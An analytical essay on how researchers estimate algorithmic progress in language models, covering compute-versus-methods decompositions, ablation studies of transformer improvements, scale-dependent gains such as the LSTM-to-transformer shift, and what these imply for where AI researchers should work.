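When researchers can't rerun old systems, they collect data on published models, estimate how performance rises with compute, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth left over after counting labour and machines. In both cases, anything researchers leave out or measure badly ends up in the remainder.

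### An estimate of sixfold a year

The best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models soon reach nearly full marks on any one test, so the group put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. It assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and s depends on how widely a test's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The group fitted these numbers to 1,324 published scores.

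It then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training recipe. The group estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with about six times less compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

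The result depends heavily on k, which the group estimated from only four models in each family:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving in compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If compute helps less, more of the improvement must come from methods, so a low k gives a high estimate. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean that methods had saved no compute.

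Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the central estimate is that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, or 54% of the total. With the group's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, methods could account for anything from 18% to 91%. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the remaining 0.25 units. This is close to the independent estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which puts growth in compute at about fivefold a year for the models that use the most, and growth in efficiency at two- to sixfold. At those rates, compute accounts for 47% to 70% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute.

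Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold per year. For each level, it tracks the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The estimate measures how quickly others can repeat a leading model's results with little compute, and it includes the training that follows pretraining.

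A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends largely on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. This is a good reason not to use the figure to measure progress at the frontier, but it may still be a fair guide to how soon a smaller developer can match the previous year's best model.

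### Better text counts as a better method

These calculations do not measure data separately, so using more text counts as more compute, and using better text counts as a better method.

Suppose two teams train networks of the same design. One uses unfiltered web pages and needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain test score. The other filters out low-quality pages first and needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same score. The calculation counts this as a threefold improvement in algorithms, although both teams used the same algorithm.

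Ho and colleagues define a training recipe as algorithms and data together. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a single growth rate for both. The two are hard to separate because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, so losses measured on different collections of text aren't comparable.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 comparison of training datasets whose creators claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own filtered text. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but newer ones may bring larger gains. In September 2026 Patel and J. Han published an essay titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data".

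If they are right, people who emphasise data have a stronger case than the usual division between compute and algorithms suggests. But choosing text also takes judgement. OpenAI's researchers had to think of using Reddit links to find good pages for GPT-2, and a lab can compare filtering methods only by training models on the filtered text. Better data is weaker evidence for theory in the strict sense, since a team can find it by trial and error.

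### Which inventions saved the compute

The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from the performance of hundreds of models that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It did not identify all the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to reproduce the figure by combining the gains from individual inventions.

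They began with ablation, which means removing one improvement from a system and measuring how much more compute the system then needs to reach the same loss. Using small transformers, they tested these components:

- **Activation functions**, which determine how a unit turns its input into an output.
- **Positional encodings**, which tell the network the order of the words.
- **Normalisation**, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.
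- **Learning-rate schedules**, which determine how the size of the adjustments changes during training.
- **Optimisers**, the rules that turn errors into adjustments of the parameters.

The choice among common schedules made almost no difference. Activation functions and positional encodings helped a little, and normalisation and optimisers helped more, but each by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will therefore probably overestimate the total.

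The group then added estimates from other work for three things it had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The total was 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The group trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

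The gap widens because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. To illustrate with invented exponents, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.10 for a transformer and C^−0.08 for an LSTM, where C is compute. Halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024 times the compute for the transformer and 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800 times, for the LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage in compute by about 5.7.

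The group also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made after 2017. As compute increased, the two models' losses fell at nearly the same rate, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute in runs of any size.

The other change whose benefit depends on scale is Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The two rules nearly agree for small budgets. But if a budget grows a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 155 times larger and Chinchilla's about 32 times larger, so a developer who follows the older rule wastes more and more compute as budgets grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this step as the correction of a mistake, which seems right, since researchers had to fix their own error as well as invent something new.

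The group extended its curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements that the group didn't count.

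These figures come from a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and a small error in either exponent would change the 352-fold figure greatly. When the group varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have rarely tried to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The group also can't be sure that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards.

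If the result is roughly right, both sides of the dispute can use it. The transformer saved more compute than all the other changes combined, which supports people who think that AI needs new ideas. People who emphasize compute can point out that in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years. The transformer became so valuable because developers kept using it with more compute.

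### One method, two rates of progress

An invented example shows how this affects measurements. In 2020 somebody discovers a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small training run and by a factor of 20 in a large one. Nobody discovers anything else for four years.

A university that does only small runs correctly measures a twofold improvement in methods over those four years, or 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19-fold a year, while a company that does large runs, also measuring correctly, finds a 20-fold improvement, or 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.11-fold a year.

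Suppose another company starts with small runs in 2020 and reaches large ones in 2024. It records an efficiency gain every year, although the only discovery came at the beginning. The total gain of 20 is the product of a factor of 2, which the method would have brought without more compute, and a factor of 10, which required both the method and the growth in compute. As with Lewontin's mortar and bricks, there is no correct way to divide that factor of 10 between the two.

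Measured efficiency gains depend just as much on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A rapid historical trend in efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

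Frequent measurement reduces the problem. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with what the previous year's methods would have achieved. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold saving. If it instead tests the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the saving is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models, an advantage that studies comparing 2012 with 2023 lack.

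### Kaplan on training and research

In December 2026 Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had trained most, though not necessarily all, of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated these figures. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

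Overestimates of this kind distort the statistical studies. If outsiders think a model used three times more compute than it did, the formula that Ho and colleagues used underestimates b by 0.168 × ln 3, or about 0.18, which equals roughly seven months of progress in methods. If the errors are larger for recent models than for old ones, methods have improved faster than the sixfold estimate implies.

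Kaplan's post also includes evidence that models can improve a great deal without better pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

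Reinforcement learning probably explains much of these differences. It is a method, but it also uses compute, both in training and when a model works through a long answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Measurements of pretraining alone miss this gain, and crediting it entirely to methods would ignore the added cost.

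Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two views are compatible because a lab uses compute both to train the models it releases and to run experiments on how to train them. Better methods reduce the compute needed to train the released models, but finding those methods takes many experiments, including ones that fail.

Experiments seem to take most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to the final training of released models, while the other 90% went to training that did not directly contribute to a released product. Other studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. At that ratio, a lab that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for final training uses 9 × 10²⁶ for other runs, about 3,000 times the compute used to train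 GPT-3.

This also affects how to read the estimates of algorithmic progress. If methods explain 54% of the growth in capability, part of that 54% still depended on compute, because labs used rapidly growing numbers of chips to find many of those methods. None of these studies can measure how large that part is, since they count only the compute in the final training run. Labs could help by publishing how they divide their compute, which is one of three measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists for the public to follow.

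### What an extra researcher adds

Tadepalli uses a simple model of this process, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress requires both labour and compute. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it.

Tadepalli applied the model to Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic increased their compute in proportion to their productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers this increase from the company's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of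 what it spent.

The formula can also inform a choice of employer. An extra researcher adds progress in proportion to (compute ÷ labour)^0.45, so their contribution depends on the lab's compute per researcher. The same researcher adds about eight times as much progress (100^0.45) in a lab with 100 times the compute per person, and nearly twice as much in a lab with four times the compute per person.

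A large lab can therefore be the best place to work even for researchers who think methods matter more than scale. They reject the first premise of the original argument but still need machines to find better methods. Kaplan's statement strengthens this version of the argument because it implies that good ideas are valuable in a company that already has the machines.

However, the exponents are assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other in AI research was inconclusive. The advantage of a large lab is smaller than eightfold if a researcher can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, and may be larger otherwise.

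The formula also assumes that the lab will let a newcomer use an average share of its machines on something worthwhile. Langford worked for a company with enormous clusters but still lacked compute for his research. Even with an eightfold advantage, a researcher who has to abandon a promising project for one a tenth as valuable would lose by moving.

Small experiments can reveal more than the argument for large labs suggests. The MIT group detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of under 30 million parameters, and university researchers could do the same for other designs. They would find it harder to recognise a method that makes small models worse and only large ones better, a possibility Gundlach and colleagues raise. They are also likely to miss methods that solve problems found only in very large runs.

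How long the largest labs stay ahead depends partly on what people want from AI. Fogelson and colleagues compare developers whose spending on compute grows exponentially with those whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. The developers with fixed budgets eventually catch up on a test with a maximum score, because the leaders have almost no room left to improve. But the leaders may stay ahead indefinitely on a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete.

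Two models can score almost the same on single steps but very differently on long tasks. Suppose one gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. They differ by less than one percentage point on a single step, but if a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the weaker model succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the stronger one 90%. A researcher who wants to build agents for long projects therefore has more reason to work where the largest computing clusters are than one who needs a model to do a single, well-defined job reliably.
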